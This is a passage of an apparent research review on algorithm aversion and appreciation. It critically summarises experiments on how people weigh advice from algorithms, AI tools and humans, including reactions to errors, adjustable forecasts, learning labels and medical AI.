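The result also does not rule out that people react more harshly to an algorithm's errors than to a human's. Suppose that seeing mistakes lowers the weight people give an algorithm's advice from 0.50 to 0.42, and the weight they give a human's advice from 0.35 to 0.33. The algorithm's advice has lost four times as much weight, but people still follow it more. An experiment that compares the two advisers only after the mistakes would find algorithm appreciation, while one that measures the change would find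 a harsher reaction to the algorithm. The findings of Prahl and Van Swol and of Darrah and colleagues could therefore both be correct.

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023), participants managed flood protection for a city and forecast a river's water level in ten rounds. Two groups received the same advice in each round, but one group's came from an "algorithm" and the other's from an "expert". The advice was badly wrong in the first round, when people who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens, and good in the other nine.

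After the bad forecast, participants did not turn away from the algorithm significantly more than from the expert. The estimated difference between the groups in the change in weight of advice was 0.007 in one analysis and −0.076 in another. A negative number means a greater loss for the algorithm. But with only 87 participants, the standard errors were about 0.13, and the 95% confidence interval for the second estimate runs from roughly −0.34 to 0.18. A drop of 0.34 would be almost as large as the average weight of advice, 0.36, so the experiment could have missed a very large extra loss of reliance on the algorithm.

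Two design features also made people less likely to react harshly. The bad advice came first, before participants had seen any of the adviser's good forecasts, whereas Prahl and Van Swol's participants had already received good advice five times. The screen showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have helped people recognise the bad forecast as an exception.

Between the second and the tenth rounds, the weight of advice rose by about 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert. The difference was significant at the 10% level the researchers had chosen, but not at the usual 5% level. When they also controlled for people's initial expectations, it was 0.32 and significant at 5%. Under this measure, revising a forecast away from the advice counted the same as revising it towards the advice. The larger rise for the algorithm is a reasonable hypothesis for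 a larger study, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

Other research suggests that longer experience can increase the use of an algorithm. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz and colleagues (2021) had people forecast a share price over 40 periods, paid them for accuracy and gave them regular feedback. According to *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, people with such experience learn the limits of their own abilities and so use an algorithm more often. By contrast, Dietvorst and colleagues gave people only 10 or 15 unpaid practice forecasts before a single choice. That may have been enough practice for people to learn that the model was imperfect, but not enough to learn that their own forecasts were worse.

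People may also care whether an adviser can improve, which a fixed statistical model cannot do. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Leffrang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Berger and colleagues in which people relied more on an algorithm after they had watched it learn.

### Errors by generative AI

Most of these experiments used simple numerical forecasts. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. In the preregistered experiment, 577 American adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time it succeeded. Under the bidding rules, it was best to bid what they thought using the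 tool was worth.

| Errors out of ten | Average bid | Value of the chance at the observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows the expected reward, which is the reward multiplied by the success rate people had just seen. Between one error and five, the expected reward fell by 20 cents but the average bid fell by only six. This suggests that people adjusted too little for additional errors. Even those who had seen only one error bid much less than $0.45, perhaps because they disliked risk, doubted that they could write good instructions or lost a lot of confidence after the first error. Every group saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show how much a first error lowers bids.

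Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, since a tool that fails at something simple seems less predictable. Average bids were $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, which was not a significant difference. But people who had seen easy errors lowered their general expectations of AI's usefulness slightly more. The study didn't compare the tool with a human who made the same errors, so it can't show whether people judge an AI's mistakes more harshly than a person's.

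### Choosing a source and weighing advice

The conflicting results may partly reflect whether participants had to choose one source outright or could combine the two.

| Experiments | Alternative to the algorithm | What participants decided | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Studies 1, 3a and 3b | Their own forecasts | Which source to use | People who had seen the model's results chose it less |
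| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 4 | Another participant's forecasts | Which source to use | People who had seen the model's results chose it less |
| Prahl and Van Swol | A human adviser with the same advice | How much to use the advice | Bad advice reduced use of the computer's advice more |
| Leffrang and colleagues | An expert with the same advice | How much to use the advice | No clear difference at first, then a faster rise for the algorithm |
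| Darrah and colleagues | A human adviser with the same advice | How much to use the advice | More weight for the algorithm |

An all-or-nothing choice can make a small change in opinion look large. Suppose the weights people would like to give a model follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and people choose the model if they prefer a weight above 0.5. Then 63% will choose it. If seeing some errors lowers the mean by 0.10, to 0.45, only 37% will choose it, a drop of 26 percentage points.

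The same person can also look averse in one design and appreciative in the other. Leffrang and colleagues' participants gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.40 and the expert 0.31. Many people who would move 40% of the way towards an algorithm's forecast would probably keep their own if they had to choose, even though they trusted the algorithm more than the expert. Letting people adjust the model's forecast removes this all-or-nothing choice and makes them more willing to use the model. *Not So Averse After All*, a study of managerial forecasting, replaces the traditional test for similar reasons, including that it requires people to abandon their own forecast.

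This explanation does not fit every result. Participants in Study 4 had no forecast of their own to give up, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it. Prahl and Van Swol found that people reacted more harshly to the computer even though they could use as much or as little of the advice as they liked. Schultze and Darrah argue that the few judge–adviser studies reporting aversion are too methodologically flawed to support firm conclusions. However, their own comparison of advisers after feedback does not directly test how much people's reliance on each adviser fell. The evidence so far suggests that all-or-nothing choices exaggerate the effect, but not that they create it.

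### What has been replicated

In 2021, Jung and Seiter independently repeated the airline task from the original research on Mechanical Turk, using the same model. In the two groups closest to the original (438 people), 67% of those who had seen no results chose the model, compared with 47% of those who had seen both their own results and the model's. The same drop appeared in three other pairs of groups, which worked under time pressure, received a fixed bonus or could select the data the model used. The four pairs included 1,840 people in total.

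The 20-point drop in the replication was larger than the 13-point drop between the same two groups in Study 3b. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so it is not good evidence that people had become more averse to algorithms between the studies. Nearly three in ten people who started the replication left before making the choice. If more of them left the groups that had to complete ten practice forecasts, the remaining groups would be less comparable. Uneven dropout is unlikely to explain much of the result in Study 3b, because its four groups ended up almost equal in size.

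*Replication report resources*, which sets out a plan for another replication, describes Jung and Seiter's as the only published one. The plan includes all four original groups, with 250 Australians in each, which would give a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Study 3b. Jung and Seiter left out the people who saw only the model's results and the people who saw only their own. Their experiment confirms that seeing both sets of results makes people less likely to choose the model, but it can't separate the effect of seeing the model's errors from the effect of people seeing their own.

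Even an exact replication of all four groups would leave the main question open, because the human and the model would still make different errors. Researchers would have to show people identical forecasts and results, label them as a human's or an algorithm's, and compare each group with one that had seen no results. They would also need to ask some participants to choose a source and others to weigh its advice, and to vary whether the alternative is the participant's own forecast or someone else's. Matching people's expectations of the two sources beforehand would help show whether they punish the algorithm because it is an algorithm or because it falls further short of what they expected.

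Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose seeing errors lowers the share choosing an algorithm by 14 points and the share choosing a human by seven. Detecting the seven-point difference between these drops with 80% power would take about 1,600 people in each of four groups, or 6,400 in total, and more if the researchers varied anything else. None of the experiments on reactions to error described here came close to that size.

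## Letting people adjust the forecast: a remedy that replicated

People who doubt a model may find it hard to choose if they must accept every forecast, even those that look wrong. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let people change the forecasts, and many more people then chose the model. Other researchers have since found much the same. But people willing to use a model are not necessarily good at correcting it.

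### How much control people need

The 288 participants in Study 1, run at a university laboratory, used nine facts about each of 20 high-school students to predict how the students ranked on a standardised maths test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told everyone that a statistical model used the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. People in the original aversion experiments had watched a model make errors, but these participants only read about them.

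Three groups chose between their own forecasts and the model's, each with different rules for changing the model's forecasts. A fourth group did not have to choose and could use the model's forecasts as much or as little as they liked. Study 2 repeated the task with 816 people on Mechanical Turk and allowed smaller adjustments.

| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 2 |
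|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |
| Change 10 of the 20 by any amount | 73% | not tested |

Study 2 was larger, so it gives the better estimate of the effect's size. In its three groups that could adjust the model's forecasts, 70% of people chose the model, 23 percentage points more than in the group that could not (95% confidence interval roughly 15 to 31). In both studies, people who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors on average, mainly because more of them used the model.

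People seemed to care little about how much they could adjust. The share who chose the model differed by three points between the 10-percentile and 2-percentile limits, with a margin of error of about nine points either way, so they may have cared somewhat. But those who chose the model used, on average, only about half of the adjustment available to them when the limit was 10 or 5 percentiles and about two-thirds when it was 2.

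The instructions may have widened the gap between the fixed and adjustable models. Before choosing, participants had to type out a sentence describing their condition. The fixed-model group typed that they would "not be able to change the model's estimates", while the other groups typed that they would be able to. Typing out the restriction may have made people mind it more than they would in ordinary use.

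In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether the remedy works only for algorithms. Some participants could use an algorithm's forecasts, and others could use those of a non-expert who had done the task before. The researchers told participants the same average error for both. Allowing adjustments of up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69% and the share choosing the person from 21% to 41%. The increases were almost the same, which suggests that people dislike committing to forecasts that aren't their own. When the forecasts were fixed, the share choosing the algorithm was more than twice the share choosing the person, the opposite of what we would expect if people were generally averse to algorithms.

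### Replications by other teams

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* reports a preregistered conceptual replication from 2025. Its 280 participants, recruited on the online platform Prolific, predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. They learned that average demand was 190 bicycles an hour and that the model was off by 80 on average.

Of the 92 people who could not adjust the model's predictions, 47 (51.1%) chose the model. Of the 88 who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 65 (73.9%) chose the model (p = 0.003). The difference is 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 37. The average error was 128.3 bicycles in the first group and 109.5 in the second. Another 100 people saw every prediction and could change it freely. Their average error was 100.0, which was not significantly different from the second group's.

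The main result therefore held with a different team, task and group of participants. However, the study did not test very small adjustments. Its limit of 50 bicycles was more than half the model's average error, about as generous as the 10-percentile limit in the original. The claim that people need only slight control still rests mainly on the original team's experiments.

Adjusting the predictions did not make most people better than the model. Only 68 of the 280 participants beat it, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. The researchers take this as a sign that seeing the predictions helps people correct the model's shortcomings. But 165 people could both see and change the predictions. Over just 20 predictions, many of them would beat the model by luck even if they made small changes at random.

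An earlier replication was less clear. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2023 paper that shares the original's main title, Cheng and Chouldechova report that their results from Mechanical Turk and Prolific only "partly confirm" the effect, and they describe difficulties in reproducing it. They also tested giving people a say in how the model was built. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. People who could both influence the model and adjust its output were no more willing to use it than people who could do only one.

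### Does it help to show how the model works?

The bicycle study also tested transparency. About half of the participants saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, affected the model's predictions. Among those who had to choose, 62 of the 97 who saw the graphs chose the model (63.9%), compared with 50 of the 83 who did not (60.2%). This difference was not significant (p = 0.724).

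The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.7-point difference runs from about −11 to 18 points, so the graphs could have discouraged some people or helped nearly as much as letting people adjust the forecast. An experiment would need about 2,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.7 points.

People who had seen the graphs made slightly smaller errors under all three adjustment rules (108.8 bicycles on average, against 115.9), but this difference was not significant either. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 1,300 to 2,000 participants, depending on the test, for a 95% chance of detecting an effect that small.

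The graphs may also have been a weak explanation, because they described the model in general and did not explain any single prediction. Participants saw them before knowing they would have to choose, and the researchers did not measure how much attention participants paid to them. The result casts doubt on whether a general explanation has much effect by itself, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless.

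### Other ways to increase use

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on interventions against algorithm aversion. The average standardised effect was 0.23, which by a standard conversion would raise the share of people choosing an algorithm from 50% to about 60%. Changes to the interaction setting had the largest average effect, 0.55, which would raise the share to about 73%.

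The increase in the bicycle study also converts to 0.55, but this is a coincidence, because the 0.55 in the meta-analysis is not an estimate of the effect of letting people adjust the forecast. As examples of promising approaches, Capogrosso and colleagues give telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective. Both could increase use of the algorithm without helping people judge its advice any better.

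The paper's abstract reports no test or correction for publication bias, no confidence intervals, and no measure of heterogeneity. If failed remedies are missing from the 32 experiments, the true average is below 0.23. The experiments also contributed an average of nearly three effects each, and effects from the same participants are not independent. Capogrosso lists an unpublished follow-up meta-analysis with a less encouraging title, *Performance up, aversion stays*.

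Another approach is to tell people that an algorithm can learn. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven preregistered studies of this idea. In one, 300 people chose whether a psychologist or an algorithm should assess someone's personality.

| What people read about the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its performance | 26.7% |
| It was right 80% of the time | 50.5% |
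| It was right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six months and 80% in its first year | 66.3% |

More of the increase came from giving a success rate at all (24 points) than from showing improvement (16 points). Participants learned nothing about the psychologist's record, so in the last two groups the algorithm was the only option with a known success rate.

People may also have taken the improving record as a sign that the algorithm had become more accurate. If it made about the same number of assessments each month, it would have needed to be right 90% of the time in the second half of the year to average 80% overall. Even someone with no views about whether algorithms learn could then sensibly choose it more often. In another study, however, the same record raised trust in an algorithm but not in a psychologist. This fits the researchers' explanation that people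 already assume humans learn from their mistakes.

A label alone can also affect whether people use an algorithm. When 200 people chose between their own estimate of an artwork's quality and an algorithm's, 43.6% chose the algorithm's if it was labelled an "algorithm" and 66.7% if it was labelled a "machine learning algorithm". *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that a "learning" label increased the use of algorithms in five studies of financial and health decisions, in which 1,167 participants were paid according to their decisions. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments with 905 people, that the preference for humans over AI was smaller when both showed improvement.

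Results from several teams therefore support the finding that people respond to evidence or claims that an algorithm learns. But people can't tell from a label how accurate an algorithm is now. If a company put such a label on a poor algorithm, people would probably use that algorithm more too.

### More use, slightly worse forecasts

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave the student-ranking task to 292 people, about half of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants chose whether to receive estimates from the model or from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. For 108 participants, the estimate counted as their prediction, while the other 184 could adjust it freely.

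People who could not adjust the forecasts preferred the algorithm in 66% of choices, and people who could adjust them preferred it seven percentage points more often (p = 0.01). The evidence for this increase is probably weaker than the p-value implies, because treating each person's four choices as independent would give about the same value. People who could adjust also received their preferred source only 60% of the time, so their choices mattered less. A small increase makes sense because participants could adjust the other person's estimates too, and the supplementary experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues suggests that this makes people more willing to accept forecasts from either source.

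The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (p = 0.04). Participants changed 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the badly wrong estimates when they did adjust them.

Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail to act as an "emergency brake". But their participants saw the same facts as the model and got no feedback. They could not tell from those facts which students would do far better than expected, so they had little chance of spotting the largest errors. The staff at the child-maltreatment hotline described earlier had information that the faulty score did not reflect, and they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. The Swiss experiment is good evidence that people with no additional information tend to make a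 model's forecasts a little worse, but it is weaker evidence about overseers who can look up more information.

### When adjustment helps accuracy

These results are compatible with the finding that adjustability improves accuracy. In the first two studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who rejected the model used their own, much worse forecasts, so persuading them to use the model improved accuracy substantially. In the Swiss experiment, everyone received an equally good estimate whatever they chose, so greater use of the algorithm could not improve accuracy, and the adjustments reduced it.

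Study 3 by Dietvorst and colleagues shows both effects. In the first round, the researchers assigned 818 people to different ways of using the model. Those who could change its forecasts freely made larger errors than those who had to accept them. In the second round, people chose their own method.

| Method chosen in the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.20 |
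| Model's forecasts, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model's forecasts, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

If 47% of people use a fixed model, as in Study 2, and the rest forecast alone, the errors in the table give an average error of about 21.5 percentiles. If allowing adjustments of up to 10 percentiles raises use to 71%, the average falls to about 19.8. If free adjustment raises use by the same amount, the average stays at about 21.5, because the errors people add by adjusting cancel the gain from wider use. Requiring everyone to accept the fixed model would lower the average to 18.2. These figures are a rough guide, since people who chose different methods may also have differed in skill. They suggest that limited adjustment is most useful where people are free to ignore the model.

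### Why use is not the same as oversight

A limit on adjustments restricts helpful corrections as well as harmful ones. Suppose a model puts a student at the 80th percentile and an overseer has strong evidence that the student belongs at the 30th. The overseer can lower the forecast only to the 70th percentile with a limit of 10 percentiles, and only to the 78th with a limit of 2. Human oversight is most valuable when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help in those cases.

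Adjusting a forecast can also make people feel better about it without making it more accurate. In the Swiss experiment, those who could adjust estimates were more confident in their predictions (48 against 41 on a 100-point scale), though these were slightly less accurate. In the first round of Study 3, people who could adjust the model freely were more satisfied than those who could not, despite making larger errors.

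The share of people who choose an algorithm doesn't show whether they reject its advice when they should. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that incorrect AI support affected people's judgments of criminal defendants even though they made the decisions themselves. A remedy for aversion that increases trust in the AI could strengthen this effect, so reducing the acceptance of wrong advice requires different remedies and tests.

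## Opposite results when only the adviser's label changes

Experiments that change only the stated source of the same advice or service have produced opposite results. In several, people relied more on the algorithm, while in others, mainly about medical care, they preferred the human.

### Algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) gave the preference for algorithmic advice its name. In its main judge–adviser experiments, the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the same number to either an algorithm or other people.

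| Task | Participants | Human adviser | Weight of advice, algorithm label | Weight of advice, human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 275 earlier participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
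| Guess the weight again | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The difference was always significant and ranged from 12 to 16 percentage points. The standardised difference was a little over 0.4 for the weight and dating tasks and about 0.75 for the songs. Logg and colleagues preregistered every experiment in the table except the first, so the result is unlikely to come from selective analysis.

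The human advisers in these experiments were always ordinary people. Someone who expects an algorithm to be more accurate than strangers' guesses has a sensible reason to give it more weight. The experiments show that people trust an algorithm more than they trust other participants, but they don't show whether people would trust it more than an expert.

Logg and colleagues showed the materials of the dating experiment to 119 researchers, recruited largely through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and asked them to predict the result. More accurate predictions earned better odds of a $100 prize. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the human advice 14 points more weight than the algorithmic advice, but participants gave it about 12 points less. Senior researchers did no better than graduate students. If the predictions followed a bell curve,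 about three-quarters of the researchers predicted aversion.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still use it too little. In a further experiment, 671 people made a visual estimate and learned where the advice came from. The human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24. The best weight for one similar person's advice is about 0.5, but for an average of 314 people it is close to 1, provided their errors are largely independent. Participants therefore fell short of the ideal by about 0.66 with the algorithm and 0.26 with the person. Researchers would see algorithm appreciation if they compared the two labels, but under-reliance on the algorithm if they compared participants with the ideal.

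### One's own judgment and professional forecasters

In their third experiment, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the original aversion research but did not show participants any past results. The 403 participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own.

Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm in both groups, but more confident in themselves than in another participant (2.86 versus 2.53 on a five-point scale). The 22-point drop therefore reflects people's confidence in their own judgment and is weak evidence about their view of algorithms. Most people in this experiment still chose the algorithm, perhaps partly because the instructions described it as a sophisticated model by "thoughtful analysts".

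The last numbered experiment compared 301 people from Mechanical Turk with 70 professionals in US national security, many of whom made forecasts at work. Everyone estimated a person's weight and the probability of three events, and then saw advice. The lay participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to people, whereas the professionals gave little weight to either. The interaction was significant (p = 0.025), but it reflects the professionals' resistance to advice in general more than resistance to algorithms.

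Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals' resistance hurt their accuracy, but their evidence comes from three events, which cannot show whether experts lose or gain by ignoring advice of this kind. They scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up squared errors and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The advice scored 0.08 on whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, 0.42 on whether Britain would formally start leaving the EU by July 2017, and 1.55 on whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016. That averages 0.68, so copying all the advice would have been less accurate than answering 50% every time. The sanctions came two days before the deadline, and if they had come a week later, the advice would have looked excellent.

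### Does a harder task change the preference?

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) used a stronger human comparison. In three preregistered experiments with about 1,500 people in total, participants estimated how many people were in photographs of crowds. They then saw advice attributed either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 pictures or to the average of 5,000 people's guesses. Averages of large groups tend to be accurate, so participants had less reason to dismiss this advice than a single stranger's guess.

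| | Extra weight for the algorithm, easy photographs | Further extra weight, hard photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: each person saw one source | 0.108 | 0.036 |
| Experiment 2: each person saw both sources | 0.027 (not significant) | 0.038 |
| Experiment 3: half of the advice was wrong | 0.059 | 0.037 |

The additional weight on hard photographs was nearly the same in all three experiments. Each estimate is only just significant (p-values of about 0.03 to 0.04), but together they average 0.037 (95% confidence interval about 0.017 to 0.056). The effect is probably real, but it is certainly small. In the first experiment, difficulty raised the weight of the crowd's advice by 0.13, more than three times that average. People may also expect a computer to be good at counting figures in a picture, which would favour the algorithm from the start.

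In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. People gave bad advice 11 points less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and over 14 points less when it came from the algorithm. This fits Prahl and Van Swol's finding that people react more strongly to a computer's bad advice. But the coefficients suggest that, on easy photographs, people still gave the algorithm's bad advice about six points more weight than the crowd's.

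### Economists and chatbots

In a preregistered experiment reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), 349 people in the UK judged whether each of five answers to economic questions was correct, earning £0.50 for each right judgment. Everyone saw the same answers, but some were told that they came from economists, some that they came from AI chatbots, and a smaller group were told nothing about the source.

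Antoniou's model separates two reasons for preferring the human. Someone may believe that humans are more able, or may simply dislike choosing an algorithm. In simplified form:

aversion = w × (believed ability of humans − believed ability of algorithms) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

Here w is the share of the judgment that rests on prior beliefs about the source rather than on the answer itself. It falls as answers become easier to assess. If someone believes economists are ten points better than chatbots, this belief gives an economist's answer an advantage of five points when w is 0.5, but only one point when w is 0.1. A dislike of algorithms stays the same however easy the answer is to check. Comparing easy and hard judgments can therefore help separate beliefs from dislike.

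The model could also explain the crowd-counting results. People who can hardly count the figures in a photograph have to rely more on what they think of the adviser. If they think the algorithm is better than a human, its advantage should grow with difficulty, as it did. Difficulty should instead increase aversion to an adviser they think is worse than a human.

Antoniou gave half the participants objective questions with mathematical answers and the other half subjective questions that called for judgment about policy or uncertain outcomes. Neither group favoured the economists. When the results are converted into percentages, participants accepted the economists' answers 2.6 points more often than the chatbots' on subjective questions (95% confidence interval roughly −4 to 9) and 1.2 points less often on objective ones (−9 to 6).

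On objective questions, participants accepted answers labeled as coming from economists about 10 points more often than answers without a named source, and answers labeled as coming from chatbots about 12 points more often. Both labels seem to have made answers more credible, by about the same amount.

The null result makes a difference of more than about nine points unlikely for either type of question. The study could easily have missed smaller preferences, since the test on subjective questions had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect. Antoniou also points out that people may not trust economists much, so the result may not extend to other experts.

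### The dispute over medical AI

The best-known evidence that people avoid an algorithm even when its stated performance matches a human's comes from medicine. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use care from an AI than from a comparable human, and would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the other way round. They found this reluctance in both real and hypothetical choices. They attribute it mainly to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is special about one's own case.

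In three of the ten experiments, participants compared a human provider with a second provider, either another human or an AI. The second provider was as accurate as the first, slightly more accurate or much more accurate. Participants rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers meant a preference for the second provider. The table shows the average ratings when the second provider was a more accurate AI.

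| Service | AI slightly more accurate | AI much more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Judging whether a case is an emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six average ratings are above 4, so on average people preferred the more accurate AI to the less accurate human. Yet the 2019 article stated that participants resisted medical AI even when they knew it performed better. Psychologists Mark Pezzo and Jason Beckstead objected in a published commentary, where they calculated that even the lower confidence limits were above 4 for all six, and that accuracy affected preferences much more than the type of provider did.

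The original team replied that it had never claimed people always prefer a human. It said people weigh the type of provider against accuracy and price, so a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh their reluctance to use an AI. By "resistance" it meant that people were less drawn to a more accurate AI than to an equally accurate human. Suppose people rate a superior doctor 6 and an equally superior AI 5, each compared with the same inferior doctor. They prefer the AI to the inferior doctor, as the commentary emphasises, but they rate it lower than the superior doctor because it is an AI, as the original article emphasises.

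In a second response, *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) welcomed the clarification but argued that readers had missed that people preferred the human only when accuracy was equal. To their knowledge, none of the more than 25 articles then citing the research had mentioned this, and at least two had wrongly cited the research as evidence of aversion to a more accurate AI. They also argued that two of the other experiments could not show whether accuracy compensates for aversion. In one, each person saw only one provider and the stated accuracy was always the same. In the other, each person made only seven choices among combinations of provider, accuracy and price, too few to compare every combination directly.

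According to the original team, the type of provider mattered most in that second experiment, accuracy almost as much and price much less. Such rankings depend on the options researchers offer. Accuracy matters more when the worst provider is right half the time than when all are right at least 80% of the time, so we can't infer from this ranking how people weigh an AI against a doctor in general.

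In a later study of US adults, accuracy outweighed every other attribute, and a clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing an AI-assisted visit by 18.4%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026). The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* adds that US Food and Drug Administration approval and the use of representative data also made people more willing to choose medical AI. These results concern which AI people will accept, so they do not measure how much less attractive an AI is than an equally accurate doctor.

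Longoni and colleagues' own follow-up experiments are consistent with this. Participants showed no reluctance towards an AI that tailored its care to their characteristics, or towards one whose decisions a human oversaw. These results suggest that much of the resistance comes from doubts about how well the AI will handle one's own case, and a general accuracy rate does not remove those doubts. An AI that is right for 90% of patients may still seem unreliable to someone who thinks their case is unusual.

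The diagnosis may also matter. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI's recommendation when the news was good, such as when their symptoms needed no medical care.

### Objective and subjective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann proposed in 2019 that the conflicting results depend on the type of task. In Antoniou's summary, people trust algorithms less for subjective tasks because they think algorithms lack the human abilities these require. Choosing shares is objective because anyone can measure the result, while recommending jokes is subjective and depends on opinion or intuition. This would explain why people welcome an algorithm's guess about someone's weight but hesitate to take its advice when the task seems to call for personal understanding.

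Longoni and Cian (2020), in *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them*, make a similar distinction between purchases made for practical reasons (utilitarian) and those made for pleasure (hedonic). They also found that people accepted recommendations from an AI assisting a human as readily as those from a human alone, so people may object to relying only on the machine's judgment.

Logg and colleagues chose the dating task because it was the most subjective one they could think of, and they still found appreciation, which counts against Castelo and colleagues' explanation. The label effect was 12 points for dating and 15 for the first weight task, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Antoniou also cites a study by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen that found little evidence of aversion in either finance or dating.

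Neither result refutes the explanation. Participants in the dating task predicted another person's rating on a scale from 1 to 100, which may have made a matter of taste look like a calculation. The human advice came from a group of strangers, who had no more information about the couple than the algorithm had. In older studies of books, films and jokes, people relied on their friends more than on recommender systems. Friends know a person's taste, so this preference may reflect the friends' better information rather than a dislike of algorithms.

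Antoniou's comparison of subjective and objective questions is a more direct test. The economists' advantage was about four points larger on subjective questions, as Castelo and colleagues would predict, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −6 to 14. At least 70% of academic economists also agreed on the answers to the "subjective" questions, so these were not matters of taste.

Ratings of trust may exaggerate how much the task matters. Antoniou asked participants how far they trusted a human or an algorithm with six tasks, using a scale based on the work of Castelo and colleagues. Their average rating did not significantly predict how favourably they judged the chatbots' answers (p = 0.206). A single question about trust in algorithms did (p = 0.006), though it explained only about 4% of the variation. People who say they would distrust an algorithm with a certain kind of task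 may still accept its answer when they see it.

Subjectivity probably affects how much people prefer one source over the other, but these experiments do not show that it reverses the preference when the human adviser, the stated accuracy and the decision stay the same.

### Which design differences could reverse the result

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiments | Human alternative | Information about accuracy | What participants did | Preferred source |
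|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, advice | Other participants | None | Revised an estimate | Algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues, choice | Another participant or oneself | A favourable description of the algorithm | Chose a source | Algorithm, less often over oneself |
| Bogert and colleagues | Average of 5,000 people | None beyond the number of people or images | Revised an estimate | Algorithm |
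| Antoniou | Economists | None | Judged answers | No clear difference |
| Longoni and colleagues, equal accuracy | Medical provider | Equal | Chose, rated or priced a service | Human |
| Longoni and colleagues, superior AI | Medical provider | AI better | Rated two providers | AI |

The human's expertise is a plausible reason for the reversal. In the table, the algorithm does best against lay people, and worst against medical professionals when accuracy is equal. A 2023 meta-analysis of judge–adviser experiments, which pooled 346 results from 17,296 people, shows that an adviser's implied quality alone can change reliance. On average, people moved their estimates 39% of the way towards the advice. The figure was 32% when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

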